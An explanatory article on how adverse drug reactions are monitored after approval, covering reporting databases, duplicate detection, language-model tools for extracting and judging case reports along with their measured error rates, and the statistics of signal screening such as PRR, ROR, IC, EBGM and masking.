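# Automated pharmacovigilance and what it shows about AI systems that monitor for harm

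## How harm from medicines is monitored after approval

Pharmacovigilance is the work of finding, assessing and preventing harm from medicines and vaccines, mostly after a regulator has approved them for sale. It exists because regulators approve these products on limited evidence. The World Health Organization (WHO), in *Regulation and Prequalification*, describes pre-approval clinical trials as studies of a relatively small number of selected people over a short time. Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2026) note in *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* that trials also often leave out vulnerable patients and can end before harms that develop slowly appear.

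The easiest limit of a trial to quantify is its size. Suppose a company gives a new medicine to 3,000 people and none of them develops liver failure. If the true rate of liver failure were p, the chance of seeing no cases among n people would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 per cent and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 people it gives 1 in 1,000. A trial of that size with no cases is therefore still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a medicine that causes liver failure in one of every thousand users, or 2,000 cases if two million people take it. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 people without a single case. Even if one case did occur, it would be weak evidence that the medicine was the cause, since people also develop liver failure without it.

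The international monitoring system was a response to the harm caused by thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness in the late 1950s and early 1960s and that caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies. In 1968 WHO set up its Programme for International Drug Monitoring, through which countries began to pool their reports of suspected harm.

Pharmacovigilance distinguishes adverse events from adverse drug reactions. An adverse event is any harmful medical occurrence after someone takes a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it. A heart attack the day after a flu vaccination is an adverse event even if long-standing heart disease caused it. An adverse event is classed as an adverse drug reaction only when someone judges that the medicine caused it. WHO's definition, which the Egyptian Drug Authority quotes in an annual report, also requires that the reaction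 be "noxious and unintended" and occur at doses used for prevention, diagnosis or treatment, which excludes overdoses.

A case report (officially an individual case safety report) is a record of a suspected reaction in one patient. Most come from spontaneous reporting, in which clinicians, patients and companies submit reports when they come across a problem. A great deal of harm never reaches a database. A signal is information suggesting a new link between a medicine and an event, or a new aspect of a known link, that deserves investigation. Many signals are never confirmed. A statistical alert is weaker than a signal, because it is a medicine-event pair that a screening method has flagged but nobody has yet assessed.

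### From one report to a decision

If a patient in Spain who takes clozapine, an antipsychotic, is hospitalised with appendicitis, their psychiatrist can report it to the national medicines agency or the manufacturer. A manufacturer has 15 days to pass on a case this serious, and 90 days for a minor one. The report then goes to EudraVigilance, the database that the European Medicines Agency runs for the European Economic Area. According to the agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the database received 1,765,581 reports in 2025 from inside and outside Europe, about 6 per cent of them from European patients and consumers.

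The next step is coding, in which staff or software translate the psychiatrist's words into a standard term from the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), and the brand name into a standard substance name. Without this step, "burst appendix" and "acute appendicitis" would be recorded as unrelated problems. *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026) found 24,537 different event terms in use across four big databases. Mistakes are common enough that the European agency recoded 84,358 medicine and substance terms in 2025. The agency also has to find duplicates, since the psychiatrist and the surgeon may both report the same case, and a journal article may describe it too. Its staff assessed 202,820 suspected duplicate pairs that year.

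Screening is the first step that analyses reports from many patients together. Software picks out medicine-event pairs that appear more often than expected from the rest of the database, a method called disproportionality analysis. In 2025 the European system produced 14,555 summaries for assessors to use in screening, covering 2,799 substances, at intervals of one, three or six months.

In the next step, validation, a human assessor reads the reports behind an alert and decides whether they justify a formal inquiry. Usually they do not. The agency's team reviewed 1,201 potential signals in 2025, of which 68 per cent came from screening the database and 27 per cent from the scientific literature. The team closed 894 of them without further action, kept 99 under watch and had 175 still open at the end of the year. It sent the remaining 33 to the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee,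 the expert body that does the full assessment. National agencies sent the committee another 27.

The committee also draws on other available evidence, including trial data, published studies, the biology of the medicine and sometimes new research among patients. Of its 60 signals in 2025, 26 led to a change in the product information that doctors and patients read, including the signal about clozapine and appendicitis. The committee judged routine monitoring sufficient for 12, and 21 were unresolved at the end of the year. The remaining signal, about hospital admissions among elderly people after a live chikungunya vaccine, led to a referral, which is a formal review at European level.

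The 1.77 million reports, 1,201 potential signals and 26 warnings are the best public guide to proportions for any large system, but they do not quite represent a single set of reports traced from start to finish. The potential signals cover only the medicines that the agency itself monitors, and a report that arrives this year may contribute to a signal several years from now.

### Which steps are automated

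*Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) contains the fullest public list of automated methods in use. It was published by the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), a Geneva body that has written guidance on medicine safety since the 1980s. The oldest method listed is statistical screening, in use since the late 1990s. Some organisations have run automated duplicate detection since at least the 2010s. Software also codes medicine names in WHO's global database, sorts incoming reports by priority at the Swedish regulator and some companies, and searches the medical literature for cases on behalf of the European agency and the Dutch monitoring centre, Lareb. Predictive models, which go beyond simple counting, detect possible signals in WHO's database and at Lareb.

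That list does not include final assessment or regulatory action. Researchers have built tools to help judge whether a medicine caused an event, but the tools in routine use mostly prepare material for a person or decide what the person sees first. A report that software ranks low may therefore get no close reading. The list is also incomplete, because companies buy much of their software from vendors who publish little about it, and large language models were mostly in early trials when CIOMS wrote.

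A working group of regulators, company staff and academics wrote the document. According to CIOMS's *Working Group XIV* page, the group first met in May 2022 and published on 4 December 2025. Well-resourced agencies and companies were already automating, in part because COVID-19 vaccination had brought them more reports than they had ever processed. In its founding note, the group welcomed relief from tedious work but warned that automation aimed only at efficiency and financial targets could remove the human judgement that makes case reports useful. It chose to write principles, such as human oversight in proportion to risk, because it expected technical rules to go out of date. The document is therefore a good source on what is in use and what specialists, some from firms with a financial stake, could agree on, but a much weaker one on how well any of it works.

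### The databases

The largest database is VigiBase, WHO's global database, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden maintains. Panajotovikj and Mestres put it at 42.4 million reports at the end of 2025, while Barrett and colleagues, who work at the centre, give 44 million from 160 countries for January 2026. The European database, EudraVigilance, held 31.25 million reports at the end of 2025, but these cover only 17.9 million cases because each update to a case is counted as a separate report. The main American database for medicines, the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), held 26.3 million reports, and its counterpart for vaccines, VAERS, held 2.7 million.

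These numbers can't be added together because the databases share many reports. After removing duplicates, Panajotovikj and Mestres found that more than half of the reports in FAERS were also in VigiBase, and the European agency forwarded 658,743 reports to WHO in 2025. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre warns on its *VigiBase Custom Searches* page against treating the reports as a sample of a patient population, since reporting habits vary and the number of people who took a medicine is often unknown. For example, leaving COVID-19 vaccines aside, consumers file 53 per cent of the reports in FAERS, whereas physicians file 71 per cent of those in Japan's national database.

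On 11 March 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single platform meant to replace seven databases that together received about 6 million reports a year and cost about $37 million a year to run. It immediately replaced FAERS and two databases for animal medicines and animal foods. Medical devices, human foods and tobacco products were to follow by the end of May. The agency also promised to publish reports in real time instead of quarterly, as before.

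Vaccines are a partial exception. *FDA in Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, explains that VAERS stays in operation and that AEMS displays its data. The headline of *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*, from the University of Minnesota's CIDRAP news service, therefore overstates the change. Mintz also found the new public dashboard almost identical to the old one for FAERS. Months later, in September 2026, FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* page still described the agency as "implementing" the system.

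FDA names "AI-based redaction and digitization tools", which remove identifying details and turn documents into usable data. *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a note from the law firm Morgan Lewis, adds that the agency credits AI with helping it enter data in near real time. These tools process incoming reports and do not judge whether a medicine did harm. Neither the launch statement nor the agency's page on the system gives an error rate for them. Mintz points out that publishing reports quickly, before anyone reviews them, may distort signals, and CIDRAP found it unclear how the agency would check the reports' credibility.

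### How to score a monitor

A monitor, whether a statistical screen or an AI system, can miss a real harm or flag something harmless. Recall is the share of real harms that it flags. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves alone. Precision is the share of its flags that are real harms, and the base rate is how common real harms are among everything it looks at. Imagine a monitor that checks 100,000 medicine-event pairs, 100 of which are real harms:

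| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real harm | 90 (hits) | 10 (misses) | 100 |
| Harmless | 4,995 (false alarms) | 94,905 | 99,900 |

The monitor has a recall of 90 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent, but only 90 of its 5,085 flags are real harms, a precision of 1.8 per cent. Precision is this low because the base rate of harm is only 0.1 per cent. At a base rate of 10 per cent, the same monitor would have a precision of 67 per cent.

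Duplicate reports can mislead later analysis, because one patient counted three times can look like the start of a pattern. Detecting them also means searching for rare cases among a very large number of candidates. Barrett and colleagues worked with about 27 million reports on medicines other than vaccines, which form some 365 trillion possible pairs. Nearly all of those pairs are unrelated, so a method that wrongly matched one in a billion would still produce hundreds of thousands of false duplicates. To measure precision, the team read a random selection of the pairs flagged by its new method and found that 54 per cent were true duplicates. To measure recall, it used duplicates already confirmed by its own centre and several national regulators, and the method found between 40 and 86 per cent of them, depending on the list. An earlier method had 41 per cent precision and 24 to 53 per cent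 recall. Results were better for vaccine reports, with 92 per cent precision and at least 80 per cent recall.

Figures like these make the field a useful test case for automated monitoring in general. People have used computers to search for rare harms from medicines for more than 25 years, at a scale where small error rates produce many errors, and they have published much of what they found. Later evidence often shows whether an alert was right, because a committee eventually reviews the same question or researchers test it in a new trial or a study of patient records. This check is imperfect, because a changed leaflet records a committee's judgement, which can be wrong, and harms that no one flagged are much harder to count.

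## Language models that read and sort adverse event reports

A case report often reaches a safety department as prose, such as a patient's email, a scanned form or an article in a medical journal. Before anyone can count it, staff or software must copy the facts into database fields, translate the event into a standard term and check whether the same case is already on file. Someone may also have to judge whether the medicine caused the event. Companies, regulators and researchers have tried language models or older kinds of machine learning on all four tasks. The tools do best at copying and worst at judging causes. Nearly all the published figures for language models come from tests on old reports.

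### Extracting the medicine, the event and the dates

In extraction, software fills in a form from free text. Given "started clozapine in March, operated on for a burst appendix on 2 May", it should record clozapine as the medicine, March as the month it was started, and a burst appendix as the event. It should also record 2 May as the date of the operation, which may not be the date the appendicitis began.

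Before companies can report adverse events described in journal articles, they have to find the articles. *BioDEX* (2023), which presents a dataset for training extraction software, describes how they do this under American rules. They search very broadly, because regulators can fine them heavily for missed reports, and then pick out urgent articles by matching words such as "life threatening". Clinicians review and refine the details before the company submits the report.

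Researchers usually grade extraction with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). A tool with 90 per cent precision and 60 per cent recall scores 72 per cent. *AE-GPT* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested several models on flu vaccine reports from VAERS, the American database of adverse events after vaccination. The best model, a version of GPT-3.5 with extra training on the task, scored 70 per cent when the phrases it extracted had to match the reference exactly and 82 per cent under a looser standard.

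Medicines are easier for language models to extract from text than adverse events. *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* (Zitu, Owen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on health records, medical literature and social media in which GPT-4 was given five worked examples. It scored about 92 per cent on medicines but only 52 to 69 per cent on adverse events. This gap is not surprising, since a medicine has a handful of names while people describe the same symptom in many ways. Better instructions can help a lot. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Kim, Oh and Jeong, 2026) cites a study on different texts in which GPT-4 reached 92 per cent on adverse reactions after researchers prompted it to find and correct its own errors.

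CIOMS describes a pilot closer to real work, in which a pharmaceutical company used GPT-4 to fill in case forms from its own source documents. Simpler extraction software had failed to bring consistent improvements. Match scores ranged from 85 to 100 per cent for clinical study cases and from 60 to 100 per cent for cases from patient support programmes. Staff had to correct an average of 2.4 of the 69.4 data points in a case. The company estimated that this saved about 20 minutes a case, or 39 per cent, though only four people took part in the timing comparison.

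Those 2.4 corrections amount to an error rate of about 3.5 per cent per data point. This average counts a wrong job title for the reporter the same as a wrong medicine, and CIOMS gives no separate figure for dates. The most troubling errors are details that the model makes up. Kim and colleagues reviewed 83 studies published up to March 2026 and found invented medicine names and unsupported claims about causes in several areas of use. A reviewer can easily miss an invented entry because it looks just like a real one, whereas a blank field is obvious.

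### Coding events to the MedDRA dictionary

Coding assigns each extracted phrase a term from MedDRA. A patient's phrase "completely wiped out" might be coded as fatigue, asthenia (weakness) or lethargy. A typical error is to choose a neighbouring term, which causes a problem only later, during statistical screening. If 12 patients describe the same exhaustion and the software spreads their reports over three terms, the screening uses three small counts instead of one larger one.

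The same ambiguity makes accuracy hard to measure. CIOMS warns that several codes may be acceptable for one phrase, so a test that allows only one will count reasonable choices as errors. CIOMS lists no event-coding tools among those in routine use and gives no accuracy figure for MedDRA coding.

In *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*, Lopez, Boccia and Sessa (2026) tested software on a related task, matching a coded event to the side effects on a medicine's label. The software first looked for an exact match. If it found none, the model DeepSeek-V3.2 decided whether the event was medically related to anything on the label. The resulting scores agreed with those of experts for 89.3 per cent of 1,562 medicine-event pairs, short of the team's 95 per cent threshold.

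### Finding duplicate reports

A duplicate detector scores how likely two reports are to describe the same event in the same patient. CIOMS uses an example to show how rare such pairs are. Suppose a database holds one million reports and 10 per cent of them have a single duplicate. If two reports are picked at random, the first has a duplicate with probability 0.1, and the chance that the second is that duplicate is about one in a million. The chance that the two form a duplicate pair is therefore about one in 10 million. The database contains about 500 billion possible pairs, and only 50,000 of them are duplicates.

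vigiMatch, the method that the Uppsala Monitoring Centre developed for VigiBase, gives more weight to agreement on rare details than to agreement on common ones. For each field, it compares the chance of seeing the two values if the reports describe the same case with the chance of seeing them if the reports are unrelated. The ratio of the two measures how strongly that field points to a duplicate. Here is how it might work for two reports about a patient on clozapine, with invented numbers:

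| Both reports agree on | Chance if same case | Chance if unrelated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 98% | 50% | 2 |
| Age | 90% | 1.25% | 72 |
| Country | 99% | 10% | 10 |
| Medicine | 90% | 0.5% | 180 |
| Date of onset | 80% | 0.05% | 1,600 |

Multiplying the ratios gives about 400 million. (The software adds their logarithms, which is equivalent.) The odds that the reports were duplicates were one in 10 million before looking at them, so they are now about 40 to 1 in favor. If one report has no onset date, that field is left out, the product drops to about 250,000, and the odds become 40 to 1 against. A disagreement, such as a different sex, has a ratio below one and so lowers the odds.

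Simple multiplication assumes that the fields are independent, but they often are not. During a mass vaccination campaign, thousands of unrelated people of similar age may get the same vaccine in the same week and report a fever. Barrett and colleagues' newer method for VigiBase is a predictive model that learns from known examples how much weight to give each kind of similarity.

Another recent system for finding duplicate reports also uses the written narrative. CIOMS describes its use at an unnamed regulator that has more than 28 million historical reports and receives about 8,000 new ones a day. The software first discards pairs of reports that differ too much on basic details. It scores the remaining pairs on both the database fields and the free text, links those above a threshold into networks, and splits the networks into tight groups. It then keeps the most representative report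 in each group and marks the others as duplicates, which statistical screening leaves out.

In an early study, the matching algorithm found 77 per cent of known duplicate pairs among vaccine reports but only 13 per cent among reports on biologics, which are medicines made from living cells or organisms. Its precision, the share of flagged pairs that were true duplicates, was 95 and 100 per cent. After revisions, its F1 score exceeded 90 per cent in some tests on medicines. The regulator's medical reviewers then labelled 2,300 reports for a final test, in which the full system performed better than the agency's existing methods. By 30 July 2025 it had screened more than 30 million reports.

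Missed duplicates inflate a pattern, and false matches remove real patients from the count. Staff can't check for either error at this scale, although they can inspect groups of duplicates when they study a particular safety question. When CIOMS wrote, the regulator still had no solid quality assurance plan and had not investigated how removing duplicates affects the signals that screening finds, though that effect is one of the main reasons for removing them.

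### Judging whether the medicine caused the event

In causality assessment, assessors judge how likely it is that a medicine caused the event described in a case report. This is hard because the report describes what happened to a patient who took the medicine, and nobody knows what would have happened to the same patient without it. Assessors therefore use checklists, such as the criteria of WHO and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, to weigh the timing, other possible explanations, and what happened when the patient stopped or restarted the medicine. If the report has enough information, they then rate the link as "certain", "probable", "possible" or "unlikely".

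The Naranjo scale, published in 1981, turns a similar list into ten scored questions. A total of 0 or less means "doubtful", 1 to 4 "possible", 5 to 8 "probable" and 9 or more "definite". For example, if a patient develops appendicitis on clozapine, earlier reports of the same reaction add 1 point, onset after the first dose adds 2, and a surgeon's confirmation adds 1. The category then depends on whether the assessor thinks something else could have caused the appendicitis. If so, the assessor subtracts 1, and the total of 3 means "possible". If the assessor rules out other causes, the same question adds 2, and the total of 6 means "probable".

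Automation of this step predates language models. CIOMS describes a company's Bayesian network, a model that combines the probabilities of linked factors such as timing, the contents of the label and the reporter's opinion. The company trained it on 50,000 past cases and tested it on 20,000 others. The network found 90 per cent of the drug-event pairs that the company's medical experts had judged causal, and the experts had judged 78 per cent of the pairs it flagged to be causal.

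*Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models for Causality Assessment of Individual Case Safety Reports* (Abate and colleagues, 2025) was the first study to test general-purpose language models for this purpose. GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro assessed 150 VAERS reports on COVID-19 vaccines using WHO's algorithm for events after vaccination. GPT-3.5-turbo showed only 34 per cent adherence to the algorithm, according to *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues, 2026). Lopez and colleagues report that its median agreement on individual questions was higher, at 71 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for Gemini. The models performed poorly at identifying whether the official product information already listed the event, and at reasoning about timing and alternative causes. Both models are now several generations old.

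Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues (2026) later tested models with medical training in *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment*. They used the Naranjo scale to assess causality in 150 reports from FAERS, the main American database for medicines. The best model, MedLlama3-8B, chose the same final category as the experts in 63.3 per cent of cases.

Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues then tested GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model, on 723 FAERS reports. Three master's students in pharmaceutical sciences and a physician who assesses cases at the drug company Novo Nordisk supplied the reference answers. On individual questions, GPT-5.2 agreed with them more often than MedLlama3-8B had agreed with its experts. But in a sample of 100 cases, it chose the same final category as they did only 45 per cent of the time.

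Missing dates caused much of the disagreement between GPT-5.2 and the human assessors. FAERS reports rarely include the date treatment began, so the assessors gave no points for timing in 99 per cent of cases. GPT-5.2 often gave 2 points anyway, because it inferred from context that the event had followed the medicine. It made the opposite error on objective evidence, giving no point in 247 cases where the assessors gave one. Overall, it overstated causality, rating 31 of the 100 sampled cases "probable" when the assessors rated none that way.

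The team then tried to improve agreement by changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. It used Bayesian optimisation, a search method that uses earlier results to pick each new setting. Agreement on the 100 cases rose from 45 to 72 per cent.

The 72 per cent score does not show how well GPT-5.2 would do on new reports, because the search was guided by the human answers to the same 100 cases. An agency with a new report has no such answers. The team also found no temperature that worked better across cases, so there is no improved setting to adopt. The results for each category imply that the assessors rated 65 of the 100 cases "possible" and 35 "doubtful", so a program that always answered "possible" would have scored 65 per cent.

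Cohen's kappa is a better measure here because it corrects for chance agreement. It equals (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement). Expected agreement is how often two assessors would agree if each assigned the categories at random but used each one as often as they actually did. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. GPT-5.2 agreed with the assessors on alternative causes in 74 per cent of the 723 cases, but its kappa was only 0.18.

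In MARCA, Lopez and colleagues from the same Copenhagen department divided the work among four agents, which are language models with separate instructions. The first agent summarises up to three research articles, and the second checks the label. The third decides whether a doctor can observe the event or only the patient can feel it. The fourth writes a causality assessment from the case details and the article summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran the first and fourth agents, and DeepSeek-V3.2 ran the other two. For three difficult questions, the system could look up similar cases that experts had already scored.

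The test covered 215 FAERS reports containing 1,562 medicine-event pairs. MARCA's final category matched the experts' for 79.4 per cent of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.59. Agreement on alternative causes was 85.4 per cent, but kappa was 0.27. On five other questions, agreement was perfect because every answer was zero, mostly for lack of information in the reports.

Unlike GPT-5.2, MARCA tended to understate causality. It scored lower than the experts on alternative causes 205 times and higher 23 times. It rated 195 pairs "doubtful" that the experts had rated "possible", and did the reverse for 100. Understating causality is the more worrying error for a safety monitor, since a reader may take "doubtful" as reassurance.

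The 79.4 per cent also overstates the software's own performance, because a junior assessor read the agents' output and assigned the scores. A junior assessor, apparently the same one, had also drafted the reference answers, which a senior expert then reviewed. One unusually long report supplied 371 of the pairs, almost a quarter of the total. Letting the system look up scored cases seemed to help. In a subset of 60 pairs, agreement on alternative causes rose from 65 to 83 per cent. But the team had chosen those pairs because the system had disagreed with the experts on at least one question, and the scored cases the system looked up came from the same set of test cases.

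A deeper problem with using experts as the standard is that they can disagree widely with each other. Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Arimone and colleagues in which five senior experts independently judged 31 medicine-event pairs and agreed barely more often than chance would predict (kappa 0.05). With agreement this low, matching a panel is weak evidence that a model is right. The Heckmann team reasonably concludes that nobody should expect a model to match one panel perfectly. They suggest using models for a first pass, with software handling the clear cases and people taking the ambiguous ones, but they leave it to future work to determine which cases are clear enough to automate.

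### Guardrails and the errors they miss

Some errors are so serious that good average performance offers little reassurance. Hakim, Painter and colleagues address these in *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (2024), published in a journal in 2025. They borrow the term "never events" from hospital medicine, where it means wholly preventable and unacceptable mistakes, such as operating on the wrong limb. A language model would make a comparable mistake if it invented a medicine in a safety report.

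Their guardrails are automatic checks on a language model's input and output. One check compares the output with the source to find medicine names that the model added or left out. Others flag uncertain output for a person to examine. A language model assigns a probability to each word it might write next, so software can highlight passages where no word was clearly the most likely.

A check on names can't catch an error that leaves the names intact. Suppose a patient stopped clozapine before developing appendicitis, but the model writes that the appendicitis began during treatment. Both versions mention clozapine, so the output passes. The same is true of a wrong dose, a lost "no" in "no rash", or a mix-up between the suspected medicine and another the patient was taking. Uncertainty flags miss mistakes that the model makes with high confidence. Neither check can correct a mistake in the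 original report or establish whether the medicine caused the event, because the report doesn't contain the information needed.

### Retrospective tests and routine use

Most studies of language models in this field are retrospective, meaning researchers run the model on old material and compare its output with existing answers. Two reviewers on Kim and colleagues' team independently rated the 83 studies. One found a high risk of bias in the evaluation design of 58 studies, and the other in 63. *Application of Language Models for the Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (Schreier, Yazdani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 49 papers and found that limited testing on outside data was holding back adoption.

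CIOMS presents the GPT-4 extraction tool and the Bayesian network as development projects, and Lopez and colleagues describe MARCA as supporting experts, not replacing them. The unnamed regulator's duplicate detector and a translation assistant launched by one drug company and its contractor in 2021 already process live reports. The assistant translates foreign-language reports into English before they are coded. It first handled Portuguese, cutting translation work by about 30 per cent, and now covers five more languages. Fewer than 10 per cent of its translations need correction. Human translators still check every translation, but the team is considering checking only a sample.

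## How statistical screening and machine learning pick out possible signals

After coding and duplicate removal, millions of reports remain, too many to search for patterns by reading. Disproportionality analysis narrows the search to pairs of a medicine and an event that are reported together more often than they would be if the two were unrelated. Newer methods also weigh other evidence, such as how complete the reports are, and some use a trained classifier to do the sorting. Adding evidence improved screening in one live test, on WHO's database VigiBase. Researchers report much larger gains for classifiers, but from weaker tests.

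### Three scores from one table

Suppose a medicine has 1,000 reports, 20 of which name appendicitis. All other medicines together have 1,000,000 reports, of which 5,000 name appendicitis. Every common score starts from these four counts:

| | Appendicitis | All other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| This medicine | a = 20 | b = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other medicines | c = 5,000 | d = 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

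The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the event's share of this medicine's reports by its share of everyone else's:

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = 2% ÷ 0.5% = 4.0

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds in place of shares:

ROR = (a × d) ÷ (b × c) = (20 × 995,000) ÷ (980 × 5,000) ≈ 4.06

The PRR and ROR are nearly equal here because appendicitis makes up a small share of the reports in both rows. They differ more when an event makes up a large share of a medicine's reports. If an event accounted for half of a medicine's reports and a tenth of the reports for other medicines, the PRR would be 5 and the ROR would be 9.

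The information component (IC) compares the observed number of reports, O, with an expected number, E. To get E, the software multiplies the medicine's total by the event's total and divides by the size of the database. Here that is 1,000 × 5,020 ÷ 1,001,000, or about 5.0. Then:

IC = log₂[(O + 0.5) ÷ (E + 0.5)] = log₂(20.5 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.9

An IC of 0 means the pair turns up as often as expected, and each additional point means a doubling.

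A PRR of 4 means that appendicitis makes up four times as large a share of this medicine's reports as of other medicines' reports, not that the medicine quadruples anyone's chance of appendicitis. The other scores don't measure risk either, and FDA warns in its white paper *Data Mining at FDA* against reading a PRR as evidence of cause. Publicity alone can raise the score. The methods guide *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* gives the example of heart failure in people taking DPP-4 inhibitors, a class of diabetes medicines. Reports can increase after a regulator's warning even when nobody has established that the medicines are to blame.

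A score becomes a statistical alert when it crosses a threshold. *Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome*, a study of a nerve disorder in the American vaccine database, uses typical thresholds. The PRR must be at least 2, with at least three reports and a chi-squared statistic (a measure of how far the table departs from chance) of at least 4. For the ROR, the lower limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval must exceed 1, with at least three reports. For the IC, the lower limit of the corresponding interval must exceed 0. The appendicitis example meets these criteria easily, with a chi-squared of about 45 and lower limits of 2.6 for the ROR and 1.2 for the IC.

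The software checks so many pairs that many can pass a threshold by chance. A threshold that wrongly flags 2.5 per cent of unlinked pairs would produce about 2,500 false alerts from 100,000 such pairs. In the Guillain-Barré study, a pair therefore counted as an alert only if it passed all these thresholds and another for the EBGM, a score that FDA uses.

### Shrinkage and the EBGM

Ratios are least reliable when counts are small. If a new medicine has one report of liver failure and the expected number is 0.1, the raw ratio is 10. A single coincidence could produce it. The IC formula cuts the ratio to (1 + 0.5) ÷ (0.1 + 0.5), or 2.5. Statisticians call this pull towards 1 shrinkage. The added halves work like a small stock of imaginary evidence that the medicine and the event are unrelated, and real reports gradually outweigh it:

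| Observed reports | Expected reports | Raw ratio | Shrunk ratio | Lower 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 10 | 4.4 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 7.0 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 9.6 | 7.8 |

The table shows ratios before the logarithm is taken, so the IC rule that the lower limit must be above 0 becomes a rule that it must be above 1. One report is far too few to trigger an alert, and three reports barely trigger one. The drawback of this caution is that the method cannot distinguish the first one or two reports of a real harm from chance, so it does not flag them.

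The empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM) also shrinks estimates based on small counts, but it uses the database to set how strongly to shrink them. *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999) recommended this approach after testing it on the FDA's reports. The paper dealt with a table of millions of cells, one for each medicine-event pair, and most cells held one report or none.

The software first uses the observed and expected counts for all the pairs to estimate how the true ratios are spread across the database. *Empirical Bayes Metrics with openEBGM*, a guide to a free software package, describes this spread as a mixture of two curves. One might cover the bulk of ordinary pairs and the other a minority with unusual ratios. For each pair, the software then combines this spread with the pair's own count to get a range of plausible true ratios. The EBGM is the geometric mean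 of that range, a kind of average suited to ratios, in which 4 and ¼ average to 1.

A drug-event pair with hundreds of reports gets a score close to its raw ratio, while a pair with one report gets a score close to what is typical of the database. FDA's white paper shows that a pair with a single report and a raw ratio of 10,000 can have an EBGM close to 1. With four reports, high scores are much easier to reach. The usual alert threshold is a fifth percentile above 2, which means an estimated chance of at least 95 per cent that the true ratio is above 2.

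FDA also stratifies, calculating the expected counts separately for groups of similar patients and then combining them. Without this, a medicine taken mainly by old people would trigger alerts for strokes and falls even if it caused neither. *pvEBayes* (2025) presents software for methods related to the EBGM that are more flexible because they do not fix the shape of the spread in advance.

### How one medicine can hide another's alert

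Shrinkage deals with chance, but the expected count can itself be wrong. Suppose that, in the same background of 5,000 appendicitis reports among 1,000,000, one medicine notorious for appendicitis has 10,000 reports and supplies 4,000 of the 5,000. A different medicine has 5,000 reports, 20 of which name appendicitis. Its share is 0.4 per cent against a background of 0.5 per cent, so its PRR is 0.8 and it looks slightly safer than average. Without the notorious medicine, the background would be 1,000 in 990,000, or about 0.1 per cent, and the PRR would be about 4.

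This effect, called masking, can delay an alert as well as prevent one. The other medicine would need 50 appendicitis reports to reach a PRR of 2 with the notorious medicine in the background, but only 11 without it. Changing the score would not help, since the ROR is also 0.8 and the IC is below 0. The notorious medicine also lowers its own IC, because its reports count towards the expected number. Its PRR is about 390, but its observed-to-expected ratio is only 80. This hardly matters for a medicine with 4,000 reports, but it could matter for one with far fewer.

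Masking can be severe in real data. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis, a FAERS pharmacovigilance study* examined reports of bone death outside the jaw in FDA's database. It included 34 negative controls, medicines that should show no link to the event. Their RORs should have been around 1, but the median was 0.16. A few groups of medicines, including bone-strengthening drugs and HIV drugs at the centre of lawsuits, accounted for so many of the cases that everything else looked protective. The study estimated the distortion at about 5.5-fold, so a medicine with a true ROR of 5 would have come out below 1.

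The obvious remedy is to remove reports that name the dominant medicines and recalculate. In the osteonecrosis study, removing 383,790 reports that named the bone or HIV drugs, which included 58 per cent of all cases, raised the median for the controls to 0.38. Removing another 188,025 reports that named steroids raised it to 0.44. Together, these removals undid about half the masking. Unmasking can also change results in unexpected directions. In *The Possible Role of Prescribing Medications, Including Central Nervous System Drugs*, a study of male infertility reports, some scores rose after unmasking, while others lost their statistical significance.

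How often masking matters is less clear. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* cites earlier work that found important masking to be uncommon in large databases and mostly confined to rarely reported events. Bone death outside the jaw is close to a worst case, because a handful of medicines account for most of the cases. The ADHD study found no strong alert for methylphenidate, but the drug made up 51.3 per cent of the comparison group, which could have hidden its alerts. The researchers sensibly repeated the comparison using children's reports on all medicines, and methylphenidate still produced no strong alert.

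### How much the choice of score matters

For years, the main agencies each used a different score. *Hypersensitivity reactions to anticancer agents* lists the PRR for the British regulator, the ROR for the Dutch centre Lareb, the IC for WHO and the EBGM for the FDA. This suggests that no score is clearly better than the others, since someone would probably have noticed by now.

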